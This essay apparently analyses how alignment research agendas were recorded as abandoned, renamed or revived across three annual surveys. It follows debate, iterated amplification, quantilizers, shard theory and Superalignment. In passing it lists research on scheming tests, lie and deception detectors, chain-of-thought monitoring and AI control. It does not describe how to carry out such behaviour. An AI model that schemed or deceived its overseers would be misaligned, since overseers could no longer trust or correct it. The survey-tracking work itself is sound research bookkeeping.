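| Provably beneficial AI: build AI with a proof that it acts in people's interests | Idea | No doubt expressed | Open Agency and Omohundro | None |
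| HCH: a person answers questions with help from copies of herself, who can consult further copies | Idea | No doubt expressed | QACI | None |
| Iterated amplification: build a trustworthy overseer in stages out of weaker ones | Idea | No doubt expressed | Critiques and recursive reward modelling | None |
| Debate: two AIs argue in front of a human judge | Idea | Renamed | Critiques and ERO | None |
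| Market-making: one model predicts what a person will end up believing, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction | Idea | No doubt expressed | None | None |
| Logical inductors: assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements | Idea | No doubt expressed | None | None |
| Impact measures: penalise an AI for side effects | Idea | No doubt expressed | "Power aversion" | None |
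| Quantilizers: an AI picks at random among its better options instead of taking the best | Idea | No doubt expressed | None | None |
| Redwood interp: interpretability research at Redwood Research | Team | Question mark | None | None |
| Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives: robots act so that people can work out their goals | Idea | No doubt expressed | Unclear: "early stage interp?" | None |
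| Aligning narrowly superhuman models: practise on tasks where a model already knows more than its supervisors | Idea | May live on | Scalable oversight, with a question mark | None |
| Automation of semantic interpretability: software proposes explanations of a model's parts as well as checking them | Idea | No doubt expressed | None | None |
| Oracle AI: an AI that only answers questions | Idea | "Not dead" | Language models | None |
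| Tool AI: an AI that helps a user but pursues no goals of its own | Idea | Absorbed | Language models with an interface | None |
| EleutherAI's accelerating-alignment project: AI assistants for alignment researchers | Team project | "Doesn't seem" active | Similar assistants elsewhere | None |

Fourteen of the seventeen entries are ideas, and the other three are the work of particular groups. Ten entries have a pointer to a successor, not counting "early stage interp?", which seems to describe the robot work more than explain where it went. The pointers are the most useful part of the list, though some are much more helpful than others.

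Of the ten pointers, only "See Hebbar" leads a reader, through the survey's wording, to an account where the people who did the work explain why it stopped. It leads to the entry for the sharp left turn group, which lists a postmortem.

The graveyard entry for impact measures refers readers to power aversion, which appears in an appendix of miscellaneous projects. It is one of two Center for AI Safety agendas there whose state Leech didn't know, so it may be dead too. The same appendix lists "side effects and human-aware AI" next to the name McIlrath, with no suggestion that this work had ended. That would be a better starting point for someone interested in side effects, but the graveyard entry doesn't mention it.

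In at least two cases, the live entries seem to contradict the graveyard. One is "provably beneficial AI", a phrase of Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Leech listed the idea in the graveyard and pointed to two newer plans for formal proofs of safety, one of which he nicknamed "Stuart Russell's Revenge". But in his live entry on reward learning, he reports that CHAI was still trying to steer AI research "towards provably beneficial systems", and that the centre as a whole had resources of about $12 million in 2021. Perhaps he meant that the hope of proofs had faded while research on learning what people want carried on, but a reader can't tell from the entry.

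The other case is automating semantic interpretability. Leech explained this as software that proposes hypotheses about what parts of a model do, whereas existing software only verified them. But the live entry on mechanistic interpretability includes "Larger models reading smaller models" among the year's outputs. This probably refers to an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. If so, researchers were doing in 2023 what that year's graveyard lists as inactive.

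Leech's remarks on oracle AI and tool AI are true in the limited sense that a language model in a chat window answers questions and can serve as a tool. But people originally proposed oracles and tools because they hoped that an AI confined to such a role would be safe, and the popularity of chatbots doesn't show whether anybody still works on that idea. At least one company did, since Leech's live entry for Conjecture gives its aim as training "a bounded tool AI" that would help against more dangerous systems.

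Pointers can also go out of date. The entry for HCH points to QACI, which borrows HCH's structure. By 2025, QACI was on the no-output list too, under the name of its organisation, Orthogonal.

Six entries have no pointer, although Leech could have given one for at least quantilizers. His live list has an entry for getting AI "to satisfice rather than maximise", or accept a good enough result, with an estimated two people working on it. Quantilizers are a well-known proposal of this kind. For logical inductors, a live entry on game theory lists "Bounded Inductive Rationality", a 2023 output on a closely related problem. Market-making has no obvious related entry, but Leech named its author, Evan Hubinger, and elsewhere listed him as a researcher at Anthropic, so readers could ask him about it.

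Leech's fullest note is on narrowly superhuman models, an agenda that Ajeya Cotra proposed: "Cotra idea; tiny followup; lives on as scalable oversight?" "Tiny followup" is the closest the list comes to giving a reason, since it suggests that few people took the idea up, but the note doesn't explain why. Cotra's proposal introduced an experimental design called sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get expert-quality work out of a model that knows more than they do. Leech lists sandwiching in another appendix as "Sandwiching (ex)", where "ex" could stand for "example" or mean that the work is over.

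His note on EleutherAI is a better model for later lists. He wrote that alignment assistants "are live", but that EleutherAI did not seem to be working on them. A newcomer learns from one sentence that the idea is still being pursued, though one group seems to have stopped working on it.

### From ideas to employers

A year later, technicalities and colleagues listed mostly teams and organisations in the graveyard. Where they named an entry's successor only on the main list, the table includes it.

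| Entry | Kind of thing | Certainty | Successor pointer | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI: the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford | Organisation | Known | None | None |
| MIRI Agent Foundations: a team working on the mathematics of agency | Team | Known | None named; some members work on alignment "elsewhere" | None |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness: a team concerned with how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI | Team | Known | Main list only: Mission Alignment | None |
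| OpenAI Superalignment | The "name" of a team | Known, then disputed | Main list only: Safety Systems | None |
| Former OpenAI staff: 14 people | People | Known | None | None |
| Krueger Lab Cambridge: David Krueger's university research group | Team | Known | Main list only: Krueger Lab Mila | None |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group's work on how language models interact | Project | Known | None | None |

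An employer-based list records people who have left the employer, some of whom still work on AI safety. Under the heading "known to be inactive", the entry for OpenAI staff names 14 people who had left the company, including "Andrej Karpathy again", since he had left once before. Three of the 14 also appear in live entries of the same edition. Jacob Hilton was working on ARC's theory of neural networks, Richard Ngo on agents made up of smaller agents, and Daniel Kokotajlo on keeping a model's reasoning readable. The 2025 edition named Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, as the head of a safety team at Anthropic.

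Krueger's lab appears in both the graveyard and the main list. He had moved from Cambridge to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the compilers gave the Mila lab the same summary, word for word, that Leech had given the Cambridge one. They found two papers from the year. The staff estimate had gone from 12 to between one and ten, so the group may have lost some people in the move, and the two colleagues named with Krueger were not the ones in the 2023 entry. But the graveyard entry is misleading as a record of research, because the agenda continued at Mila.

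The compilers named the successors to OpenAI's teams in the headings of the main list. One heading reads "OpenAI Superalignment Safety Systems" and another "OpenAI AGI Readiness Mission Alignment", apparently with the old name crossed out in each. The compilers had "no detail" about Mission Alignment, and they were inconsistent about what replaced Superalignment. The heading gives Safety Systems, but one of the compilers told the reader who objected that the whole team had dissolved that a different OpenAI team, Alignment Science, was continuing the work. The reader let the wording stand, and the graveyard still lists only the Superalignment name as dead.

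The shift loses the most information where an organisation had many lines of research. FHI's entry is only its initials. Its researchers worked on several unrelated subjects, and a reader can't tell which of them continued elsewhere and which ended when the institute closed in 2024. Quantilizers and logical inductors both came out of MIRI. In 2023 each had its own line, so someone searching for either term would have found it. In 2024 the whole agent foundations team has one line, which doesn't mention what the team had been trying to prove. The compilers write in their introduction that "MIRI is a policy org now", but they don't explain whether the institute changed direction because the mathematics was disappointing or because policy had come to seem more urgent.

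The compilers had some reason to list employers rather than ideas. A lab closes on a particular day, and outsiders can check that it has closed. Nobody can be equally sure that an idea is dead, since a student may be working on it unannounced, and Leech's question marks reflect this. The wording changed from "seem to be dead" to "known to be inactive" partly because the later entries were things whose status could be checked. The names are also useful because someone who wants to find out why a line of research at OpenAI ended now has 14 people to write to, although several of them, such as Alec Radford, were better known for building models than for safety research.

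Only one entry in 2024 is research that a newcomer might think of repeating. It is the Alignment of Complex Systems group's plan to study how language models negotiate with, manipulate and otherwise affect each other, and to develop general hypotheses about large systems of them. In 2023, Leech estimated that the project had four staff and about $300,000. He gave the same staff estimate for the group's other agenda, a theory of how agents combine into larger agents, and two people appear in both entries. The theory stayed on the main list in 2024. The group may simply have chosen between two projects, but this is a guess from staffing figures, and the graveyard entry gives no evidence for or against it.

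### The 2025 list and things that "didn't pan out"

The 2025 graveyard has three entries. On the Alignment Forum, Arb Research put them in a section that is collapsed by default.

| Entry | Kind of thing | Certainty | Successor pointer | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation: judging by its name, a relative of iterated amplification designed to resist manipulation | Idea | Known | None | None |
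| "Half of FAIR including JEPA": part of Meta's fundamental AI research lab, and a design for AI that learns by predicting abstract features of its input | Organisation and idea | Known | None | None |
| Science of Evals: research into what makes tests of AI models trustworthy | Idea | Known, with an exception | "But see" | None |

The compilers partly returned to listing ideas, but their entries give even less detail than Leech's. The first doesn't name a researcher. The second doesn't specify which half of the lab the compilers meant, and the same edition's entry for Meta still includes a team called FAIR Alignment.

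Science of Evals is an odd entry for another reason, which is that work very much like it appears elsewhere in the 2025 survey. The phrase was a slogan in 2024, when technicalities and colleagues listed an article called "We need a Science of Evals". By 2025 evaluation was large enough to have its own top-level section, which includes a systematic review of methods for evaluating AI safety and a paper on best practices for rigorous benchmarks. The compilers presumably added "but see" because they had noticed such exceptions. They may have meant that people had abandoned a particular programme under that title, or the hope of a unified discipline.

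This list does little to fulfill the edition's promise to track things which "didn't pan out". An idea that didn't pan out is one that somebody tried, with disappointing results. An agenda can be inactive for many other reasons, and none of the three entries includes any information about results.

The promise is better kept in the live entries, which include several papers with discouraging conclusions. CAST, a proposal to give an AI the single goal of remaining open to correction by people, was among the outputs of 2024, and "Serious Flaws in CAST" was among the outputs of the same line of work a year later. "Obstacles in ARC's research agenda" appears under heuristic explanations, and capability evaluations include a note on some early tests for scheming that, according to its title, "had limited predictive power". A reader can learn a good deal from these titles about what failed. But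 the compilers didn't mark them as failures or connect them with the graveyard, and all of them belong to agendas that were still active. Leech also moved his commentary on the year into a separate essay of about 6,000 words, where his judgements are more likely to appear than in the list.

### Dates, successors and reasons

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Ideas or research projects | 14 | 1 | 2 |
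| Teams, organisations or people | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Entries with a date | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entries with a successor pointer | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Entries with a stated reason | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table counts the EleutherAI project under teams and half of FAIR under organisations. It counts only what the compilers wrote in the graveyard list itself. Including the pointers from the main list would make the 2024 figure three.

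The graveyard may have shrunk from 17 entries to three mostly because the later editions covered less time, rather than because interest in dead agendas fell. In 2023 Leech had no earlier edition to work from, and his list covers much of the field's history. He and his co-authors started each later edition from the previous year's list, so they mainly recorded what had changed in about a year. The high share of employers in 2024 may be partly because FHI closed and many well-known people left OpenAI that year.

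None of the 17 entries from the 2023 list appears among the ten later ones. A newcomer who opens only the 2025 edition will not learn from its graveyard list that anyone worked on market-making or impact measures. To see all 27 entries, she has to know that the earlier lists exist and open each of them. The compilers could have avoided this with almost no effort by copying the old list into the new edition.

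The lack of dates matters less for the later lists, because a reader can check whether the previous edition still listed an agenda as live. The 2023 list was the first, so a reader can't check its entries this way. Work on logical inductors, for example, could have stopped in 2017 or in 2023, and knowing which would help a reader decide whether the old objections still apply to today's models.

### Status notes outside the graveyard

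Some of the surveys' information about stopped work appears outside the graveyard lists, where readers are unlikely to look for it. In an entry on ordinary fine-tuning, which is listed as live, Leech mentions "Redwood's defunct harmlessness finetunes", a project the graveyard doesn't include. He labels an agenda on the science of deep learning "Old" but leaves it under work on how models learn. In the section on corrigibility, which means getting an advanced AI to keep accepting correction, he calls a discussion thread extremely good and adds that "none of the authors are working on this!!" Nobody had started that work, so it isn't an abandoned agenda, but this may be the most valuable status note in the edition for a newcomer looking for neglected ideas.

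A few notes record a change of direction. In 2024, technicalities and colleagues renamed the entry on shard theory "(Descendents of) shard theory". The theory holds that an AI's behaviour comes from many small learned influences, or shards. The compilers wrote that it was now "more of an empirical ML agenda", meaning that the theorists had turned to experiments on real models. In the graveyard, this note would have been a good pointer to the agenda's successor.

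Two of Leech's notes mention money. In the 2023 appendix of miscellaneous projects, he asks whether a "Greene Lab Cognitive Oversight" project exists and writes that the closest thing he found had received "only" $13,800. He doesn't claim that the small grant explains why he found so little. The other note introduces an appendix on biological approaches, such as enhancing human intelligence or using brain data to train AI. Leech thought it unclear whether more than two people were actively working on any of them, and added, "Seems like it would need a billion dollars." This guess about a whole field might be wrong, but it is an explanation a funder could act on. He gave no explanation as clear for any of the 17 agendas in the graveyard.

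## What happened to the agendas of 2023 in later editions

The graveyard lists include very few of the agendas that were live in 2023. Leech's main list had 55 entries that year. By December 2024, technicalities and colleagues had moved one to the graveyard and one to the no-output list. Another 45 still had live entries, though often under a new name or as part of a larger entry. Two have only doubtful matches, and six seem to have disappeared without a note.

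### Matching the entries

These counts cover every entry with a one-sentence summary on the main list of *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, but not bare links or the appendices. An entry counts as continuing if a later edition has a live entry that has the same aim and shares a name, an organisation or distinctive wording with it. "Kept" means that the entry still stands alone with much the same name or description, and "renamed" means that both have changed substantially. "Merged" means that the entry was combined with others or became part of a wider one. A match is doubtful if the later entry describes similar work by different people, or related work by some of the same people.

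| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 | The entries in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 30 | 11 | Capability tests, red-teaming, concept-based interpretability, causal abstractions, mild optimisation, AIs supervising AIs, the learning-theoretic agenda, behaviour alignment theory, natural abstractions, Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
| Renamed | 8 | 9 | Model anomalies, mechanistic interpretability, developmental interpretability, prosaic alignment, social-instinct AGI, reward learning, DeepMind's scalable alignment, ARC's theory work, Apollo Research |
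| Merged | 7 | 11 | Activation engineering (two entries), Redwood's control work (two), guaranteed-safe AI (two), hierarchical agency, two game-theory groups, understanding optimisation, the AI Objectives Institute |
| No-output list | 1 | 1 | QACI |
| Graveyard | 1 | 0 | None |
| Doubtful match | 2 | 14 | In the next table |
| None of these | 6 | 9 | Leap, imitation learning, cyborgism, Elicit, Conjecture, the sharp left turn project, boundaries, the disempowerment formalism, performative prediction |

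Superalignment and David Krueger's lab count as renamed in 2024, because each was listed in the graveyard under its old name but had an active successor on the main list.

The six entries with no match in 2024 are imitation learning, recognising unfamiliar data, concept extrapolation, the sharp left turn project, the disempowerment formalism and performative prediction. They appear to have been left out without a note, but some may be missing only from the web copies, some of which drop headings and list items that were only links. For 2025, the last row shows only that an agenda had no live entry and was not in the graveyard. Some copies of that edition also leave out the no-output list, which could include a few of the organisations concerned.

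Small agendas were much more likely to drop out. Leech estimated staff numbers for 40 of the 55 entries. All 23 with more than about four people still had a live entry in 2024, compared with 11 of the 17 with four or fewer. Large agendas may last longer because one departure can't end them. They are also easier for compilers to notice, and these counts don't show how much each explanation contributes.

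In the second year, the number of clear matches fell from 45 to 31. Arb Research's new headings, rather than abandoned agendas, probably explain much of the drop. Leech had listed eight of the 14 doubtful matches under the name of a lab or team, whereas the 2025 headings are mostly types of solution.

| Entry in 2023 | Nearest live entry in 2025 | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions between language models | Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Same group, but perhaps a different project |
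| EleutherAI's interpretability work | Black-box make-AI-solve-it | One shared researcher |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Heuristic explanations | Same technique, different people |
| Indirect deception monitoring | Lie and deception detectors | Similar aim, different people |
| Externalised reasoning oversight | Chain of thought monitoring | Different people and a different plan |
| Editing facts in a model's weights | Unlearning | Removing knowledge was only part of the aim |
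| Recognising unfamiliar data | RL safety | Overlap on one problem only |
| Concept extrapolation | Iterative alignment at pretrain-time | Same researcher, no mention of the agenda |
| Superalignment | Black-box make-AI-solve-it | Similar aim, no link to OpenAI |
| Anthropic and New York University's oversight work | Debate | Same subject, different people |
| Causal foundations | Google DeepMind | A working group with no entry of its own |
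| Shard theory | Unlearning | A shared researcher and method, but not the theory |
| FAR AI | Lie and deception detectors | Part of the group's work |
| Krueger's lab | Assistance games | One of the lab's interests |

Between 31 and 45 of the 55 agendas were still active in 2025, depending on how many of the 14 doubtful matches are real. These doubtful matches far outnumber the agendas from this list that the compilers later moved to a graveyard.

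### Seven agendas that may have gone quiet

Two of the seven agendas most likely to have gone quiet were already missing from the 2024 edition. The first is the sharp left turn project, whose members had moved on to the broader question of how an idealised agent chooses actions for their consequences. They hoped to find out which part of the problem was worth solving and to express their insights mathematically. In 2023 Leech recorded $269,200 in funding and perhaps two staff, and listed a postmortem. The 2024 edition has no entry for the project, so a reader who started there would probably never find the postmortem.

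Some of the work seems to have continued after the project ended. In a comment on the 2023 edition, a researcher said one piece of work had grown out of "a subproblem we ran into" and was really about optimisation. This was probably the work on catastrophic Goodhart, which Leech lists under "Understanding optimisation". He names Thomas Kwa, a former member of the project, in that entry. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises for it. In 2024, technicalities and colleagues listed "Catastrophic Goodhart" under iterative alignment. By 2025, Kwa was listed under tests of AI autonomy with METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

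Concept extrapolation, the other agenda missing in 2024, was Stuart Armstrong's approach to the problem that a model can learn the wrong lesson from limited examples. If everyone labelled "happy" in its training pictures is also smiling, the model could have learned to recognise either happiness or smiles, and the difference won't show until it is given a picture of someone who is happy but not smiling. Armstrong wanted models to extend their concepts safely to such cases, and to "become conservative and ask for guidance when facing ambiguity". In 2023, Leech estimated a staff of four and listed a primer and the solution to a toy problem.

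Arb Research names Armstrong again in 2025, under "Iterative alignment at pretrain-time". One of that entry's two outputs is "ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement", and ACE is apparently short for "algorithm for concept extrapolation", so the agenda had probably continued all along. But its old name doesn't appear in the 2025 headings, so a reader would have to recognise either Armstrong or the abbreviation to find it.

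The other five agendas were active in both 2023 and 2024. QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) was Tamsin Leake's proposal for a goal written entirely in formal mathematics. The question and answer are two pieces of real-world data, and in the interval between them a person works on the question. The AI's goal is defined by what that person would have answered if the question had been different, so in effect the AI finds its goal by consulting a mathematical simulation of the person. The plan was first to define a goal that a computer with unlimited power could safely pursue, then to design a limited AI that would pursue it well enough.

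In 2024, technicalities and colleagues added a second researcher, Julia Persson, to QACI's entry and listed one output, on whether a kind of mathematical starting assumption would be benign. A year later, QACI's organisation, Orthogonal, was on the no-output list. An agenda that averages about one output a year will often have a year with none, so this is weak evidence that QACI had ended. The fall in its listed funding is another sign of trouble, but the compilers don't link it to the lack of output.

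In 2023, Conjecture's agenda was cognitive emulation. The company wanted to limit AI designs to systems that imitate parts of human reasoning, on the theory that an AI with human-like habits of thought would be less likely to behave in extreme ways. Leech estimated 11 staff. The 2024 entry is called "Cognitive Software" and describes tools for writing, running and combining "cognitive programs". Emulating human reasoning had become the last step, "Phase 5" of the company's roadmap. The compilers wrote that Conjecture was "still working on cognitive emulations" and estimated one to ten staff.

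The 2025 edition has no live entry for this work, though Arb Research does list Alfour, presumably Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour, among the critics of iterative alignment. The 2024 edition also included the company's *The Compendium* in a list of manifestos. Conjecture may have moved from building systems to arguing about them, but it could equally have continued its engineering in private, since a company with private investors has less reason to publish than a group that depends on grants.

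Shard theory is the easiest agenda to trace. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner took humans as their model and hoped developers could choose training methods that strengthen the shards friendly to people. By 2024 the agenda had turned to experiments. Its outputs included "Shard Theory - is it true for humans?" and gradient routing, a method for confining what a model learns from particular data to a chosen part of the model. The compilers also listed eight critics.

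In 2025, Arb Research lists the gradient routing paper under unlearning, because developers can use the method to remove dangerous knowledge. Alex Cloud, who worked on it, is listed there too. Another 2025 entry, "Human inductive biases", is about learning from how people acquire traits such as honesty. That idea was one of shard theory's starting points. The experimental tools and part of the original motivation have survived, but no heading shows whether anyone still believes the theory. A newcomer can't tell whether the experiments disproved it or the researchers found a use for their method that didn't depend on the theory.

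Cyborgism was a plan to speed up alignment research by closely combining people with language models while leaving the people in charge. Its supporters, including a researcher known as Janus, opposed handing the research to autonomous agents. The 2024 edition repeated the 2023 summary and listed one output, Pantheon, an interface for thinking with language models. The 2025 edition has no live entry for cyborgism, and the outputs it lists under other headings include "Automating AI Safety: What we can do today" and "Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do". The field may have moved towards the automation that cyborgists opposed. Working closely with a language model may also have become too ordinary to count as an agenda.

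The last of the seven, boundaries, was an attempt to describe mathematically what separates an agent from its surroundings. If an AI could recognise such a boundary, developers might be able to define part of morality as not crossing it without permission. Leech listed Chris Lakin as working on this full time, with less than $100,000 in funding and a workshop planned for early 2024. In the next edition, the staffing estimate had fallen to half a person, the funder was unknown and the only output listed was "Chris posts". Lakin was still following the entry, and commented to replace a link to "a very old post" with a better one. By 2025 boundaries was no longer on the main list. David Dalrymple, whom the compilers had also named under boundaries, appears in 2025 under guaranteed-safe AI, but he was already working on that in 2023, so this doesn't show that the boundaries work continued.

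### Debate leaves and returns

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate in their 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*. Their main argument came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who hears one expert can settle questions whose answers have short proofs, a class called NP. If she hears two perfect debaters argue, she can in principle settle any question in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes working out who wins many complicated games. Each debater has to defend only the step the other attacks, so the judge never needs to check the whole argument.

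Irving and his co-authors also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each picture. When two AI debaters took turns choosing those pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. This showed that debate could work when a lie was easy to expose, though pixels are much simpler than arguments.

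In December 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious difficulty that had emerged from trials with human debaters, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that neither side knows where the mistake is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to point to a false step.

Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth, but a lie about prime numbers can be easier to defend. A quick test can show that a huge number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible divisors into a million ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains an actual divisor. At least one of these claims about the ranges must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If the judge picks a range at random,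 she will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

Three years later, debate was in Leech's graveyard, with the note that it was "now called Critiques and ERO". The note gives no reason for the listing beyond the new name and doesn't mention obfuscated arguments. In the same edition, the critiques of Anthropic and New York University's live agenda include a link on that problem, labelled "obfuscation", and another labelled "it doesn't work right now (2022)". Both links explain a good deal about the trouble with debate, but neither is attached to the graveyard entry, and Leech doesn't claim that these criticisms led anyone to stop.

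Work on debate had also continued in more places than the graveyard note suggests. In the 2023 edition, the outputs listed for the Anthropic and New York University agenda included "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts". Irving was the only person Leech named under Google DeepMind's scalable alignment work. Elsewhere in the edition, DeepMind's outputs included "doubly-efficient debate", which is designed so that an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation even against an opponent who uses far more.

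In 2024, technicalities and colleagues listed papers on debate under at least three entries, without giving debate its own heading. Arb Research later created a live entry called "Debate", with six outputs. It has the same theory of change as DeepMind's scalable alignment entry had in both earlier editions. The new entry also lists two people from the 2024 DeepMind entry, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, where Irving had moved by 2024. This is a revival by the definition used here, because an agenda from the graveyard became a live entry again, but the research never stopped, and the clearest change is that debate now has its own heading.

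The compilers don't explain this return either, but one of the 2025 papers on debate suggests a possible technical reason. "Prover-Estimator Debate" describes a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second debater no longer has to find the exact mistake. The paper proves that honesty can win under certain assumptions, which partly answers the problem of obfuscated arguments. The summary of the 2025 entry, however, begins with the claim that it is easier "in the limit" to argue convincingly for the truth. Barnes and Christiano had challenged that claim, but the summary doesn't mention any dispute.

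### Other apparent returns

Automated interpretability also seems to have revived after being placed in the graveyard, though the 2023 edition already included related work on its main list. In 2024, technicalities and colleagues had an entry for Transluce, an organisation with an estimated six staff that builds AI tools for explaining other AIs. Its outputs included "Scaling Automatic Neuron Description", and EleutherAI had a paper on automatically interpreting millions of features. In 2025 the approach had its own heading, "AI explanations of AIs", with five outputs. The area grew fast in those two years, so anyone who avoided it because of the graveyard would have missed that growth.

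The change to assistance games was more a matter of wording. In an assistance game, an AI and a person work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has to learn it from what she does. Leech put "provably beneficial AI" in the graveyard but used almost the same phrase for this kind of research in his live entry on reward learning. A year later, the summary of "Assistance games / reward learning" still used the phrase: "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". In 2025, Arb Research dropped the phrase but kept the agenda, listing five outputs and including Stuart Russell among the names.

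Quantilizers never had a live entry, although mild optimisation, the wider agenda they belong to, stayed on the main list in all three editions. A quantilizer ranks a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, by how useful they seem, then picks at random from the top fraction q. If ordinary actions cause an expected harm of c, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most c/q, so with q set at 0.1 it is at most ten times that of ordinary actions. An AI that always takes the highest-ranked action has no such limit.

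Leech named nobody under mild optimisation in 2023, but a reader told him about a project in Potsdam. In 2024 the entry listed three people, including Jobst Heitzig, who leads that project, and Jessica Taylor, who introduced quantilizers. Heitzig's group gives an AI a target to meet instead of a quantity to maximise. In 2025 the entry listed four outputs. Quantilizers are therefore best described as one technique within a small active agenda, and a two-word pointer would have been enough to show this.

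Two items from the 2024 graveyard also have counterparts in 2025. One is "MIRI Agent Foundations", which corresponds to "Agent foundations", a live entry with ten outputs in 2025. The graveyard entry covered only one team, and technicalities and colleagues already had a live entry for Alex Altair's group, which works on the same mathematics, so the 2025 entry isn't a return.

The other item is closer to a real revival. The Alignment of Complex Systems group's work on how language models interact was inactive in 2024, and no live entry that year was mainly about the subject. In 2025, Arb Research added a section on systems of several AIs. The group and its leader, Jan Kulveit, are named under "Theory for aligning multiple AIs", which has 12 outputs. They may have resumed the old project, or they may be listed because of their separate theory of how agents combine. This is the only agenda in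 the graveyards that might have stopped and then restarted, but the entries don't provide enough information to tell whether it did.

### Following the pointers from iterated amplification

Naming the successor to an abandoned agenda is useful only if work on the successor continues. The 2023 graveyard of abandoned agendas has an arrow from iterated amplification to its successors, critiques and recursive reward modelling. According to the main list, OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build recursive reward modelling, and the team's own entry lists it as one way for AI to help with oversight.

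The first step was already disputed in the comments. A reader was surprised not to find iterated amplification anywhere, and Leech replied that it was there under an abbreviation and that people now used other names, such as scalable oversight. The reader objected that these were different things. Iterated amplification can in principle run without people once there is a weak AI that can be trusted, whereas in recursive reward modelling a person, helped by AIs, keeps judging the work. Scalable oversight is the problem both proposals try to solve. On this account, the arrow leads from the old idea to a rival solution rather than to a new name, and someone who follows it could easily conclude that the original had been absorbed when people had in fact stopped discussing it.

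A year later, technicalities and colleagues listed the Superalignment name in the graveyard because the team had dissolved. They kept the plan for recursive reward modelling on the main list but changed the builder from "Superalignment" to "OpenAI", without giving evidence that OpenAI still planned to build it. The successor entry, on automated alignment research, repeated the old theory of change and listed one output, "Prover-verifier games", which is about getting models to write solutions that are easier to check.

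The same edition describes recursive reward modelling in two conflicting ways. In the entry on assistance games, the compilers call recursive reward modelling and reinforcement learning from human feedback (the standard method of training a model on people's ratings) "the industrialised forms" of reward learning. This implies that companies already use recursive reward modelling on a large scale, but the other entry presents it as a future tool. Leech had used both descriptions in 2023. Both could be right if companies used a simple version and OpenAI planned a more ambitious one, but neither entry makes that distinction.

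In the 2025 edition, Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment, and recursive reward modelling has no heading. The closest active entry, "Black-box make-AI-solve-it", covers the use of existing models to improve and align later ones. It shares one name, Jacques Thibodeau, with the 2024 entry on automated alignment research. A reader tracing iterated amplification to this entry has to consult three editions, accept a disputed first step and make the last connection herself.

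Iterated amplification depends on factored cognition, breaking a hard question into parts that separate helpers can answer. In the 2024 editorial, the compilers asked whether OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, was "the revenge of factored cognition". If so, part of an abandoned safety agenda had become a way to make AI more capable. The compilers did not answer the question, and the graveyard does not refer to it.

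### Have the live agendas changed completely?

Some particular agendas survived the five years before 2023, so Leech's remark that the live agendas had "changed completely" in that time is too strong if it means that none did. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, published in 2018, was still live in 2023. So was reward learning at Russell's centre in Berkeley, which Leech described as something people were "still looking at". Debate also dates from 2018 and was live under other names. In a footnote, Leech makes an exception only for vague topics such as "ontology identification", and Kosoy's programme is much more specific than those.

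He may still have been right about most of the field. Many of the 2023 entries concern language models that barely existed in 2018, and nobody made a comparable list that year from which to count the agendas that later disappeared. The claim is therefore hard to test except through counterexamples, and turnover could have been very high even though a few agendas survived.

The prediction for 2028 is easier to test, because the starting list exists. Leech planned to check whether the turnover would be total again and suspected that "a couple" of agendas would last. After two years, 31 of the 55 were still live on a strict count, and 45 on a generous count that includes doubtful matches. If the same proportion of the remaining agendas disappears in every later two-year period, about 13 will be left after five years on the strict count (55 × (31/55)^2.5) and about 33 on the generous count (55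 × (45/55)^2.5).

Both figures are well above a couple. They could be too low, since agendas that survive the first years are probably more likely to last, or too high, if a change in how people build AI makes many agendas irrelevant at once. The strict count also partly reflects a single reorganisation of the headings in 2025, which may not happen again. The gap between 13 and 33 comes entirely from uncertainty about which entries match, so whoever makes the comparison in 2028 will need to settle which entries match before deciding whether Leech was right.

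## Reasons published elsewhere and whether the reviews carry them

None of the 27 entries in the three graveyards states why work stopped. For some well-known agendas, though, the people who ran or worked on them explained why in public, usually in a blog post. These endings should have been the easiest to record, since the compilers only needed to link to the explanation.

Eight endings or cutbacks of this kind are well documented. In four, researchers were disappointed with their results or progress, and in the other four, an organisation closed, split or changed its priorities. In each case the next edition could have stated the reason, linked to an explanation, or done neither. Some web copies of the 2024 edition leave out links, so a line with no link there may originally have linked to an explanation.

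### The sparse autoencoder experiment

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the most detailed explanation. The team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's internal activity from a few features at a time. Researchers hope that each feature, or latent, will match a concept that people recognise, but nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so it is hard to tell how well the method works. The team therefore looked for a practical task that a person could describe without mentioning interpretability. It reasoned that sparse autoencoders should already be useful for something if they were eventually going to help people detect deception.

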